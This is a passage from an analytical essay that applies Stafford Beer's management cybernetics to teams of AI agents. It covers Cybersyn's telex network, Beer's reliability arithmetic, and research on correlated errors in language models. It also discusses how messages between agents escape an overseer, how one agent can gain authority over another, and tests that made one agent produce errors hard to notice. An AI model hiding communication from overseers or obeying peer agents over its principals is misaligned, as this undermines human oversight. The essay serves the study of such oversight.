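Whether an auditor can give orders is less clear. The VSM Test equates System Three Star with the parasympathetic nerves, but in *Brain of the Firm* these nerves do more than inspect. They come from high up in the nervous system, and their effects on an organ mostly oppose those of the sympathetic nerves. A rise of pressure in one part of the heart makes it beat faster through the sympathetic nerves, while a rise in another part slows it down through the parasympathetic ones. Beer thought firms often worked like this, with an eager development division pushing a project forward and a cautious finance director holding it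 back, although textbooks teach that everyone should have one boss. By this reading, an auditor who can stop A1's work is a second boss, and A1 may receive contradictory orders. An auditor who only reports to the chief does not change the chain of command.

The usual answers to the five questions are as follows.

| Channel | Who may open it | Which way it runs | What it carries | Can it command? | Who keeps a record |
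|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayol's bridge | Two members, with their superiors' consent | Across | A matter that both are working on | No | Both superiors hear the result |
| System Two | Whoever is responsible for all the units | Between the units and a common plan | Timetables, standards and reservations | No, but units should keep to the plan | The plan is open to all the units |
| Direct dealings between units | The work requires it | Across | Goods, services and unfinished work | No | The units, if anyone |
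| Unofficial contact | The people concerned | Across | News, warnings and favours | No | Usually nobody |
| Algedonic alarm | Anyone, or any program, with the means to raise it | Up | Where something is wrong and how badly | No | Whoever receives it |
| System Three Star | Senior management | Down to the work and back up | Full detail, now and then | Only if the auditor may stop work | The auditor |

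### The telex network in October 1972

In October 1972, Chilean lorry owners and shopkeepers who opposed Allende's government stopped work to bring it down. The government turned to Cybersyn's telex network, which until then had carried production figures from factories. Fernando Flores, the official who had first invited Beer to Chile, set up an emergency centre with eight commands, including one for transport and one for food. Regional centres followed. Beer wrote that within a day the network was carrying 2,000 messages a day, around the clock. Split evenly, that would be about one message every six minutes for each command.

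According to Medina, the messages helped the government send raw materials, fuel and vehicles where they were most needed, keep track of its own lorries, and find out which roads were open. Medina describes a central hub in the presidential palace and separate centres for areas such as transport, industry and energy, all linked by telex to one another and to the shop floor.

This network doesn't fit into any single row of the table, because it carried information up, such as a factory's report that a road was blocked, and orders down, such as an instruction to send a lorry north. Two of Beer's senior colleagues sorted the incoming messages. They treated those that needed an instant decision as algedonic alarms and condensed the rest into a general picture. The same telex machine could carry an alarm and then an order, so the five questions apply to each use of the network rather than to the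 network as a whole.

The channel differed from the foremen's telephone calls in that the government opened it, officials could give orders through it, and every message came out on paper. According to Medina's 2006 article, members of the Cybersyn team and senior officials monitored the traffic. Most factory workers did not know that Cybersyn existed, and its engineers often ignored the workers' committees and dealt directly with management. As a result, few people in the factories could see what the government did with the information the factories sent.

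This helps explain a disagreement about whether the project as a whole was centralised. Beer called the October network decentralising, and some of it was, because the regional centres could act for themselves. Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, accused Cybersyn of being too centralised. Judging the system by where news could enter it favours Beer, while judging it by who could read all the news gives more support to the magazines.

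It is also hard to say how much the network achieved. A senior minister told Beer's colleagues that the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without it. According to Medina, Gustavo Silva, an energy official, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal lorries to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers. Both judgements come from people on the government's side who had just come through a crisis.

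Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tested this statistically, using monthly figures for twenty sectors and a model of how the loss of transport should have affected each one. The strike cut Chile's industrial output by about 9 per cent. The four sectors that the government had given priority did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 index points. But when Edwards reassigned the priority label to other sectors at random, the gap between priority and other sectors was at least as large as the real one about one time in ten, so the result could be due to chance. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and help from the army. Food and drink, which needed the most coordination, got no measurable protection.

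Even if the benefit is real, it is hard to credit the messages alone, because the army helped too. The result also has little bearing on unplanned links, since the Chilean team had chosen where to put each telex machine.

Some of the channels that formed during the strike were unplanned. Neighbourhood councils and volunteer committees began to supervise the supply of food, and in places they connected producers directly with consumers. Beer described these bodies as largely self-generating. By the end of the year the government had accepted them as part of its policy, and Beer was incorporating them into a new version of his model. The committees were still distributing food as before, but their channels had become official, so an overseer who had classified the links in October would have needed to update the list by December.

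### Shared files and messages between agents

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. Anthropic suggested letting subagents save some of their results to files and send the lead agent only a short reference to each file, so that long results don't lose detail when agents retell them.

In this arrangement, a worker saves its report to a file and passes only a reference up the chain of command, so the report itself bypasses the chain. The orchestrator knows that the report exists and where to find it, but may never read it. The file creates a cross-link if other workers can open it, even if the developer didn't intend one, but not if only the orchestrator can.

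Unlike a telephone caller, the writer of a file also does not choose who reads it. A1 may leave a note about dates for B2, and C3 may act on it as well. If the developer lets all nine workers read and write to a single folder, this creates 9 × 8 = 72 possible pairs of writer and reader, and in 54 of them the two workers belong to different branches.

On the fifth question, the file preserves what A1 wrote, whereas the foremen's calls kept no record of what was said. But the overseer can't tell from the file who read the note unless the system logs each reading, and if A1 overwrites the note, the version B2 relied on may be lost. To find out what B2 knew at noon, the overseer needs the file, its old versions and the log.

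Some coding products go further and let the agents in a team message each other directly. How to classify this depends mostly on the settings. If lead A and lead B must approve the contact and then receive a copy of what A1 and B2 agreed, it is close to Fayol's bridge. If A1 and B2 can message each other at any time and the messages go into a log that nobody opens, it is closer to the foremen's telephone, because Fayol wanted superiors to be told and a log informs them only if they read it. If the team also has a list where each agent claims a task before starting it, the list is System Two, because it stops agents from duplicating or undoing each other's work.

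The question about orders is harder for agents than it was for the foremen. A foreman could tell that "we've changed the date format" from an equal was news, and could refuse if the same person said "rewrite your program". A language model receives both as text. If B2 does whatever A1's messages tell it to do, A1 has gained an authority that isn't on the chart. A developer can mark each message with the sender's role and instruct B2 to treat messages from equals as information only. This works as long as B2 obeys the instruction, which the developer would have to test.

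The alarm and the audit are easier to apply to AI agents. An alarm might be a program that alerts the overseer whenever the number of customer records falls, without asking any agent whether the fall matters. In an audit, the overseer might read A1's complete working record instead of lead A's report on it. Neither needs a link between workers, so a developer can include both in a team whose agents otherwise communicate only along the tree.

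### Levels, and what the list leaves out

The same link can count as a different kind of channel when viewed at a different level. Beer told users drawing his model to treat each division as a black box and chart its internal affairs separately. In his example, a corporation with six divisions of six companies each would need 36 charts at the company level alone. For the team of thirteen agents, a top-level chart shows only three branches, and so only three possible links between branches. It merges the 27 pairs of workers in different branches into those three links and omits the nine pairs who share a branch. An overseer using this chart could record that branches A and B are in contact without knowing which of the nine pairs of workers between them is responsible.

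Official and unofficial channels are harder to tell apart when people belong to several organisations. Leonard (1999), in *A Viable System Model*, applied Beer's model to knowledge workers, who may be self-employed, part of a temporary network and on a company's payroll, sometimes all at once. For such a worker, a conversation that bypasses the company's chain of command may be an ordinary report in the network. An agent that works for two teams would be in the same position, and each team's overseer might mistake the other team's reporting line for an unofficial contact.

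A developer could specify the six channels that The VSM Test lists, and the alarm it describes separately, for a team of agents. In Beer's account, nobody can lay down the connections of an anastomotic reticulum in advance, so a developer could not specify one. If the agents start contacting each other on their own, the developer has to decide whether the overseer gets a copy of their messages.

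## Beer's argument that cross-links make fallible members reliable

Beer's argument gives developers a reason not to stop AI agents from contacting each other on their own. In chapter 14 of *Brain of the Firm*, he argued that a multinode, or densely linked group of managers, will hardly ever make a mistake, even though its members are fallible. In his calculation, the chance that thirteen managers make a wrong decision falls from about 98 per cent when they keep strictly to the chain of command to a third of one per cent when they talk freely.

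### The calculation for thirteen managers

The chief of the firm of thirteen has to say yes or no to an important plan, and the right answer, known only with hindsight, is yes. Beer assumed that a division head gives good advice seven times out of ten, because some of the head's own advisers are incompetent or want the head's job. A director judges the advice correctly eight times out of ten, and the chief nine times out of ten. Beer thought these figures were charitable.

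The chief asks the directors for their views separately so that they can't gang up on the chief, and the directors do the same with their division heads. Each superior has also privately decided to say yes only if all three subordinates do. A director's three division heads all say yes with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The director judges this correctly eight times in ten, which leaves 0.343 × 0.8 = 0.274. All three directors say yes with probability 0.274³, or about 0.02. The chief judges their advice correctly nine times in ten, which leaves just under 0.019, so the firm makes fewer than two right decisions in a hundred.

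Beer then redrew the chart. The division heads now discuss the plan with each other and try three times to get their view across to their director. Their advice also reaches the other directors and the chief. The chief joins the three directors as a colleague, and the average chance of judging correctly among these four seniors is (3 × 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.825.

In the new calculation, a message fails only if all three attempts to send it are wrong, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027, so it gets through with probability 0.973. A senior needs correct messages from three sources and must then judge them correctly, so each senior is right with probability 0.973³ × 0.825 = 0.76. The group fails only if all four seniors are wrong, which has a probability of 0.24⁴ = 0.0033. Beer added the condition that the members "really collaborate".

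### How much of the gain comes from the voting rule

The two charts have different rules as well as different links. A single no anywhere in the tree stops the plan, whereas the multinode needs only one correct attempt out of three to get a message through and one correct senior out of four to decide the matter.

Changing the rule alone, without adding any cross-links, raises the success rate from 2 per cent to 89 per cent. The tree keeps its twelve lines, but each superior now says yes if at least one subordinate does. A director then hears a yes with probability 0.973 and passes it on with probability 0.973 × 0.8 = 0.778. At least one director says yes with probability 1 − 0.222³ = 0.989, so the chief is right with probability 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89.

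Majority voting, a more ordinary rule, also does far better than unanimity. Suppose each superior follows the majority of three subordinates, and a misjudgement reverses the advice. At least two of the three division heads are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. A director is right after judging good advice correctly or bad advice wrongly, which has probability 0.8 × 0.784 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.670. A majority of the three directors is right with probability 0.746, and the chief with probability 0.9 × 0.746 + 0.1 × 0.254 = 0.697. This is no better than asking one division head, so there is still plenty of room for cross-links to help, but the tree is much more reliable than Beer's figure suggests.

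Beer admitted that he had biased the tree example by knowing that the answer was yes. Without hindsight, he wrote, a chief who is hard to push into a wild scheme sounds much more sensible. He didn't make the same allowance for the multinode. Suppose the right answer is no, and each senior is still right 76 per cent of the time. A group that acts on any single yes is right only if all four seniors say no, which has a probability of 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.334, so it is wrong about 67 per cent of the time.

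Applying the multinode's rules from the bottom up gives nearly the same answer. At least one of three attempts carries a false yes with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. A senior hears a false yes from all three sources and accepts it with probability 0.657³ × 0.825 = 0.234. The probability that at least one of the four seniors accepts a false yes this way is 1 − 0.766⁴, or about 0.66.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), comparing hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Beer's tree is an extreme hierarchy, and the last step of his multinode is a polyarchy. Committees that require some number of yes votes fall in between. The possible rules give the following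 results for four seniors who err independently and are each right 76 per cent of the time.

| Yes votes needed | Chance of rejecting a good plan | Chance of accepting a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 0.3% |

Beer reported only the top figure in the middle column. If the group follows the majority and tosses a coin when the vote is two against two, it errs equally often on good and bad plans. All four seniors are wrong with probability 0.003, exactly three with probability 0.042, and exactly two with probability 0.200. The coin toss gives the wrong decision in half of the two-against-two cases, so the group's total probability of error is about 0.145, some 44 times Beer's figure.

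The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Requiring two yes votes instead of one raises the chance of rejecting a good plan by about 4 percentage points and lowers the chance of accepting a bad one by about 42. If good and bad plans are equally common, acting on a single yes makes sense only when missing a good plan is more than ten times as bad as backing a bad one. That may be true for a team looking for leads in a research problem, but it is certainly not true for a team deciding whether to delete a company's old customer records, which would be wiser to require all four votes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best committee size and level of consensus, and included the cost of evaluating each project more often. Beer did not count the time or effort the extra messages take, although he complained elsewhere in the chapter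 that real multinodes take far too long to decide.

### Three copies of the same mistake

The figure of 0.3³ is another fault in the calculation. Beer wrote that the three messages on each line "are not independent" and then multiplied their chances of error as if they were. He may have meant that the messages reinforce each other, so that one bad attempt need not spoil the others. But the chance that all three are wrong is 0.027 only if their errors are independent.

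This is reasonable when the errors arise in transmission. If a director mishears a division head on a bad telephone line, a second call will probably fix it. But a division head who has misunderstood the plan will give the same wrong explanation on every call. In Beer's story, the 30 per cent error rate comes from incompetent and self-interested subordinates, so repeating their advice does not improve it.

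Suppose that half the time the three messages are copies of one another. A message is then right with probability ½ × 0.973 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8365. Each senior is right with probability 0.8365³ × 0.825 = 0.483, and all four are wrong with probability 0.517⁴, or about 0.07. If the messages are always copies, each senior is right with probability 0.7³ × 0.825 = 0.283, and the probability that all four are wrong rises to 0.717⁴, or about 0.26. If the seniors also make their mistakes together, having four of them doesn't help, and the group is wrong 72 per cent of the time.

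These are correlated errors, mistakes that several members tend to make together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cross-links can cause such errors. In the multinode, all the seniors receive the same advice, but the figure of 0.24⁴ treats each senior as if they had heard different advice. Suppose the repeated messages are independent, as Beer assumed, but all four seniors rely on the same three sources. The probability that all three are right is 0.973³ = 0.921. Otherwise, they mislead all four seniors together. The group's error is then 0.079 + 0.921 × 0.175⁴, or about 0.08, which is 24 times Beer's figure.

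### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Beer believed that the brain already works like his multinode. He wrote that, without its letters, his redrawn chart would pass for a picture of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Nerve cells are much less reliable than managers. Many of the fibres that seem to lead to a cell stop short of it, a modest amount of alcohol changes the firing thresholds of millions of cells, and Beer cited an estimate that about 100,000 cells die every day. Despite all this, people still behave roughly as they normally do.

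This shows that a brain can lose many of its parts and keep working. It is weaker evidence that many unreliable judges together reach sound judgements. A drinker who can still walk home may well make a bad business decision. Alcohol also affects all those millions of cells at once, so drunkenness is a poor example of independent error.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, had worked out what it takes to build a reliable machine from parts that fail at random. The lectures, published in 1956, support Beer's general idea that a whole can be more reliable than its parts, but their result depends on conditions that Beer's managers don't meet.

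One of von Neumann's basic parts takes three inputs and passes on whatever the majority of them carry, but fails with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). A director who follows the majority of three division heads is such a part, with ε = 0.2 and η = 0.3. The formula gives the director an error of 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.3 of a single division head. Adding further levels of directors like this one would push the error towards one half, the same as tossing a coin. Von Neumann showed that repeated majority votes can hold errors down only if ε is below one sixth. Beer's chief, who errs one time in ten, is within this limit, but the directors' ε of 0.2 is above it.

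Von Neumann also pointed out that a machine cannot be more reliable than the part that produces its final output. If Beer's chief makes the final decision, the firm will be wrong at least 10 per cent of the time, however good the advice is. Beer avoided this limit by having the four seniors decide together, but somebody still has to turn four opinions into one instruction.

In von Neumann's solution, a bundle of many lines carries each message. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its lines are on, and no if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between counts as a failure. This works only if each part fails less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. With parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 2,000 lines reduces the chance of failure to 0.0026, close to Beer's 0.0033. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run eight hours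 between errors. The comparison is loose because von Neumann was analysing machines that handle logic signals, and Beer was describing a board of directors. Still, von Neumann needed thousands of lines and parts that hardly ever failed, while Beer claimed a similar result for thirteen people who err between 10 and 30 per cent of the time.

Von Neumann also addressed the copying problem, which Beer did not. In his design, some parts split one line into three copies, which always carry the same signal. Before the next vote, the machine has to shuffle the lines so each majority part receives inputs from different places. Loops are dangerous for the same reason. A signal that returns to the part it came from can create strong correlations, and the machine may then store a mistake and keep repeating it. The five cross-links in the team of thirteen agents created five such loops. If worker A1's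 wrong note about the date format comes back to A1 through B1 and C2, A1 may take it as confirmation.

Von Neumann thought his scheme followed a fixed plan too rigidly and that the nervous system probably worked on rather different principles. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better nerve cells than real brains could be expected to have. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch described von Neumann asking how he could drink three glasses of whiskey and still think, speak and walk, an example very close to Beer's.

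McCulloch had another answer that relied less on voting. He thought that command in the brain stem's reticular formation passes from point to point, and he called the resulting stability "redundancy of potential command". A team of agents would do something similar if A1 took the lead on dates and B2 on the program that reads them, with either ready to take over if the other failed. This seems to describe what Beer's foremen did better than his arithmetic does, but the members must be able to tell which of them should be in charge.

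### Language models that make the same mistakes

Each vote in Beer's calculation has only two possible answers, but he thought important decisions had many more. In his example of launching a new product, the managers choose among 4 production strategies, 8 marketing strategies, 8 financial plans, 4 staffing policies, 16 lines of research and 8 sales plans. That makes 131,072 combinations, or 17 bits. If members who got it wrong picked a wrong combination at random, two of them would almost never pick the same one, so agreement would be excellent evidence that they were right. A developer might hope that AI agents' errors will rarely match either, especially if the agents run on models from different companies.

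Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that hope on more than 350 models. One of their datasets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against the third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks, because a wrong option can be close to the right one and attract any competent model. But it will still mislead an overseer who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right.

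Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market that has the same form as the last step of Beer's calculation. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, so an applicant is shut out only if every firm rejects them. If twenty firms chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) should be shut out. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent were. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the gap is error. But multiplying the firms' rejection rates can greatly underestimate how many applicants are shut out when the firms tend to reject the same people.

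Similar mistakes also affect models that check other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance. The measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

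Nine models then judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a more capable Llama model right only 67 per cent of the time. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and found only correlations, so the results may not carry over exactly to agents doing long tasks. The results still give an overseer reason to doubt that one model will reliably catch another's errors.

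*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the number of independent votes on a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the number of independent votes by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1) times the average correlation. For this panel, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Thirteen such models would provide only about 2.3, and no number of them would provide more than 2.6.

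The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the 1,000 items, almost exactly the same as its best member, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94 per cent. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Kohli scored the models against the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, and many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be readings that the models share and most annotators don't. The annotators' errors were much less correlated than the models', which suggests that Beer's managers might have had an advantage that a team of agents lacks.

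Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combined this kind of measurement with Sah and Stiglitz's question about voting rules. In their simplest model, each member's score has a private part and a part that all members share. If the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and each member is right with probability p, the error rate of a majority vote never falls below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ), however many members vote. Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit.

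To estimate ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truth of statements. Between open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. If Beer's seniors were that correlated and each was right 76 per cent of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for one alone. Asking a single model the same question three times was almost useless because its answers had a median correlation of 1.00. The repeated messages in Beer's multinode would therefore be close to copies.

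The voting rule also mattered in the same experiment. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on Li and Hai's scale. Setting the required number of yes votes according to how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was, while treating the models as independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account as well cut it to 50.77, so for these committees more than four fifths of the improvement came from fitting the rule to the seriousness of the mistakes.

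Later in 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported the same pattern in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

A developer can't prevent this just by keeping the agents apart. The models in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gave signals for trading shares without communicating, and they still agreed. Beer's chief kept the directors apart to get independent advice, but a developer who removed every cross-link between language models might still not get it.

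### What a vote leaves out

The best reply on Beer's behalf is that cross-links are for asking questions, which his arithmetic leaves out because it only counts answers. Beer partly made this point himself when he called discussion "a growth process" and wrote that decisions are not really about counting heads. In his story of the oversized metal sheet, asking the customer one question would have helped, while polling the managers again would not have.

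In the Colombian law results, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The knowledge was usually somewhere in the group, but the majority vote failed to bring it out, so a better method might improve the results a lot. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting how many agents gave each one. An agent that can show where a calculation went wrong deserves more weight than five agents that repeat the result.

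Beer's evidence from real firms is hard to use here. He measured how many possibilities remained open as a group of managers worked towards a decision. The number should have fallen steadily, but in every real case he had met, it suddenly rose partway through. The managers had either gone back on an earlier decision or redefined the problem. Beer saw this as a weakness, though some of the reversals may have corrected mistakes. He kept the cases confidential and printed an invented example instead, so nobody can check whether the final decisions were better.

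Questioning can also do harm. Beer conceded that people usually call the way a multinode works "politics", and that it gives its members plenty of chances to manipulate each other. Even honest members can talk a colleague out of the right answer.

Suppose A1 is wrong 30 per cent of the time and B2 can question A1's work through a cross-link. If B2 corrects half of A1's mistakes and wrongly overturns 10 per cent of A1's right answers, the error rate falls to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. If B2 instead overturns 25 per cent of the right answers, the error rate is 0.325, which is worse than without the link. When B2 corrects half the mistakes, the link reduces errors only if B2 overturns less than about 21 per cent of the right answers.

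Correlated errors also make this harder. If B2 shares most of A1's misconceptions, it might correct only a tenth of A1's mistakes while overturning a tenth of A1's right answers. The error rate would then rise to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Whether the link helps therefore depends on how often B2 corrects A1 and how often it misleads A1, and Beer gave no figure for either.

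## How cross-links change the spread of information and error

A link between A1 and B2 also affects other agents, because B2 may pass on what it learned from A1. Some of the clearest work on when extra links are worth having is about leaves. A leaf has to carry water from its stem to every part of its blade with a limited amount of vein material. If each part takes a steady amount of water, the best network is a tree, with no loops.

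The reason is that a thick vein needs less material than several thin ones that together carry the same water. In the physicists' models, a vein takes C^γ units of material, where C is its conductance (how easily water flows through it) and γ is usually below 1. If γ is ½, one vein of conductance 4 takes 2 units, while two veins of conductance 2, which together carry the same water, take 2.83. Merging veins therefore saves material, until only one route leads to each part of the leaf.

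Many real leaves are full of loops, though. To find out why, Katifori, Szöllősi and Magnasco (2009), in *Damage and fluctuations induce loops in optimal transport networks*, changed the steady-flow model in two ways. First they cut each vein in turn and looked for the network that wasted the least energy across all the cuts. This ruled out trees, because any cut to a tree separates part of the leaf from the stem. A ring of thin veins around the edge would be enough to keep every part connected, but the best networks had many more loops than that. Then they left the veins intact and moved the demand around, with only one point in the leaf drawing water at a time. The best networks had loops in this case too.

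In *Fluctuations and redundancy in optimal transport networks*, Corson (2009) reached a similar result with randomly varying flows, but found loops only when γ was above a threshold. Below it, trees remained best because merging veins saved enough resources to outweigh the benefit of a second route. Variable demand therefore favors loops only if extra links don't use too many resources.

Katifori and colleagues also cut the main vein of a lemon leaf and injected a dye at the stem. The dye flowed around the cut, running backwards through two side veins, and reached the tip. According to Scientific American's *In Natural Networks, Strength in Loops*, the vessels on the surface of a rodent's brain form a mesh, and blocking one has little effect. The vessels that dive from the surface into the brain form no loops, and when one is blocked, the tissue around it dies. In the tree of thirteen agents,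 the single link between each branch and the orchestrator is a similar weak point.

Katifori and colleagues wrote that the veins in their model "anastomose", the verb behind Beer's term. But the leaf models probably understate how much cross-links help agents deliver messages, because each message is a distinct item sent from one particular agent to another. Corson excluded networks of this kind, such as telephone networks, because tree layouts suit them badly and the best ones are highly interconnected. The leaf models also leave out error. Water cannot be true or false, and water that goes down one vein is no longer available to another, whereas A1 can send the same false note down every link it has.

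### Adding links to a hierarchy

Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, built a model for messages. They began with a pure hierarchy and added links one at a time, at random, but with some pairs of members likelier to get a link than others. The chance for each pair is proportional to

e^(−D ÷ r) × e^(−x ÷ h).

D is the depth of the pair's lowest common superior, with the top of the hierarchy at depth 0. The organisational distance x is √(d₁² + d₂² − 2), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of levels from that superior down to each member. The parameters r and h set how quickly links become unlikely as D and x grow.

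In the team of thirteen agents, leads A and B have D = 0 and x = 0. Workers A1 and A2 also have x = 0, but their common superior is lead A, so D = 1. For A1 and B1, D = 0 and x = √6, or about 2.45. If r and h are both 0.5, the three pairs have weights of 1, 0.14 and 0.007 respectively. The first new link is about 134 times as likely to join leads A and B as workers A1 and B1.

Different values of r and h produce different kinds of organisation. If both are close to zero, all the early links connect the chief's direct subordinates to each other, forming what Dodds and colleagues called a core-periphery network. If both are very large, the links are random. A large r with a tiny h links only members who share an immediate superior ("local teams"), and a tiny r with a large h links members of different divisions regardless of rank. Intermediate values give what they called a multiscale network,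 with links at every level but most of them near the top.

Members then send each other messages, and a further parameter sets whether they write only to close colleagues or to anyone. A member who receives a message for somebody else knows only roughly where the recipient sits in the organisation, and passes the message to whichever neighbour is closest to the recipient. Dodds and colleagues measured congestion as the share of all messages that the busiest member handles.

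Most of the tests used a hierarchy of about 3,900 members, with six levels and five subordinates to each superior. Multiscale networks relieved congestion at least as well as the other kinds over a wide range of settings, and usually much better. Nearly all of that relief came from the first 3,900 or so added links, about 0.05 per cent of the possible pairs. Networks with random links or local teams needed roughly ten times as many. Core-periphery networks sometimes did as well as multiscale ones, but a slight change in r or h could turn the best of them into one of the worst. If members wrote only to their close colleagues, all the networks performed equally well, so extra links gave no benefit.

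In another test, Dodds and colleagues let members write to anyone and asked how large an organisation could grow before its busiest member had to handle more than 570 messages per time step. The limit was about 1,600 members with random links, 1,800 with local teams, 2,400 with random links between divisions, 5,500 with a core and periphery, and 9,300 with a multiscale network.

Cross-links change the flow of messages even in a tree of thirteen agents. If every agent writes equally often to every other, the orchestrator sends, receives or passes on 77 per cent of the messages. Adding three links between the leads cuts this to 15 per cent. Each lead still handles 54 per cent, which now makes the leads the busiest agents. An overseer who reads only the messages that the orchestrator handles would no longer see most of the traffic.

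Dodds and colleagues also removed members from the top down and measured the largest group that was still connected. Multiscale networks began to break up only after the top four of the six levels were gone, almost as late as random networks. Those four levels hold only 156 people, or 4 per cent of the organisation, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Local teams did worst. Without cross-links, the team of thirteen breaks into three groups of four when the orchestrator fails. The three links between leads prevent this, but they don't help if the leads fail too. In that case, the five cross-links between workers from the earlier example keep some of the nine workers connected, but the largest group has only three members.

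In this model, every message is true and a member who fails disappears. But an agent that has misunderstood a date format stays in the network and keeps sending messages, which can be false.

### One faulty agent

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad comparison of agent teams with a faulty member. It tested six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced. Two systems were linear, with work passing one way, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. Two were flat, with all the agents talking to each other. Two were hierarchical, with one agent above others that also talked among themselves, such as a judge above two debaters.

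The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations, and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty. In one method, they rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make errors that were hard for others to notice. In the other, which is closer to an honest mistake, they left the agent unchanged and put errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines.

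On average, performance fell by 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 per cent in the flat ones and 23.7 per cent in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both methods. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the hierarchical systems, one figure for each method, and does not explain the discrepancy.) Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6 per cent, and least in translation, by 4.7 per cent.

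This comparison does not establish that a hierarchy with cross-links works best, because the six systems also differ in their instructions, their number of agents and how long the agents talk. One of the flat systems has only two agents, so a single faulty agent is half the team, but in one of the hierarchical systems it is a quarter. Huang and colleagues credited the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question, rather than the link between the agents below it. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same team with and without the link. The scores also cover only the finished work, so they do not show whether an overseer would have found the faulty agent.

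### Direct links below an orchestrator

A year later, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came closer to such a test. They changed the structure while keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, agents communicated only with an orchestrator. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct links between workers, so they most closely match a tree with cross-links.

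The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Kim, Gu and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A turn in the table is one exchange of reasoning and response.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
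|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
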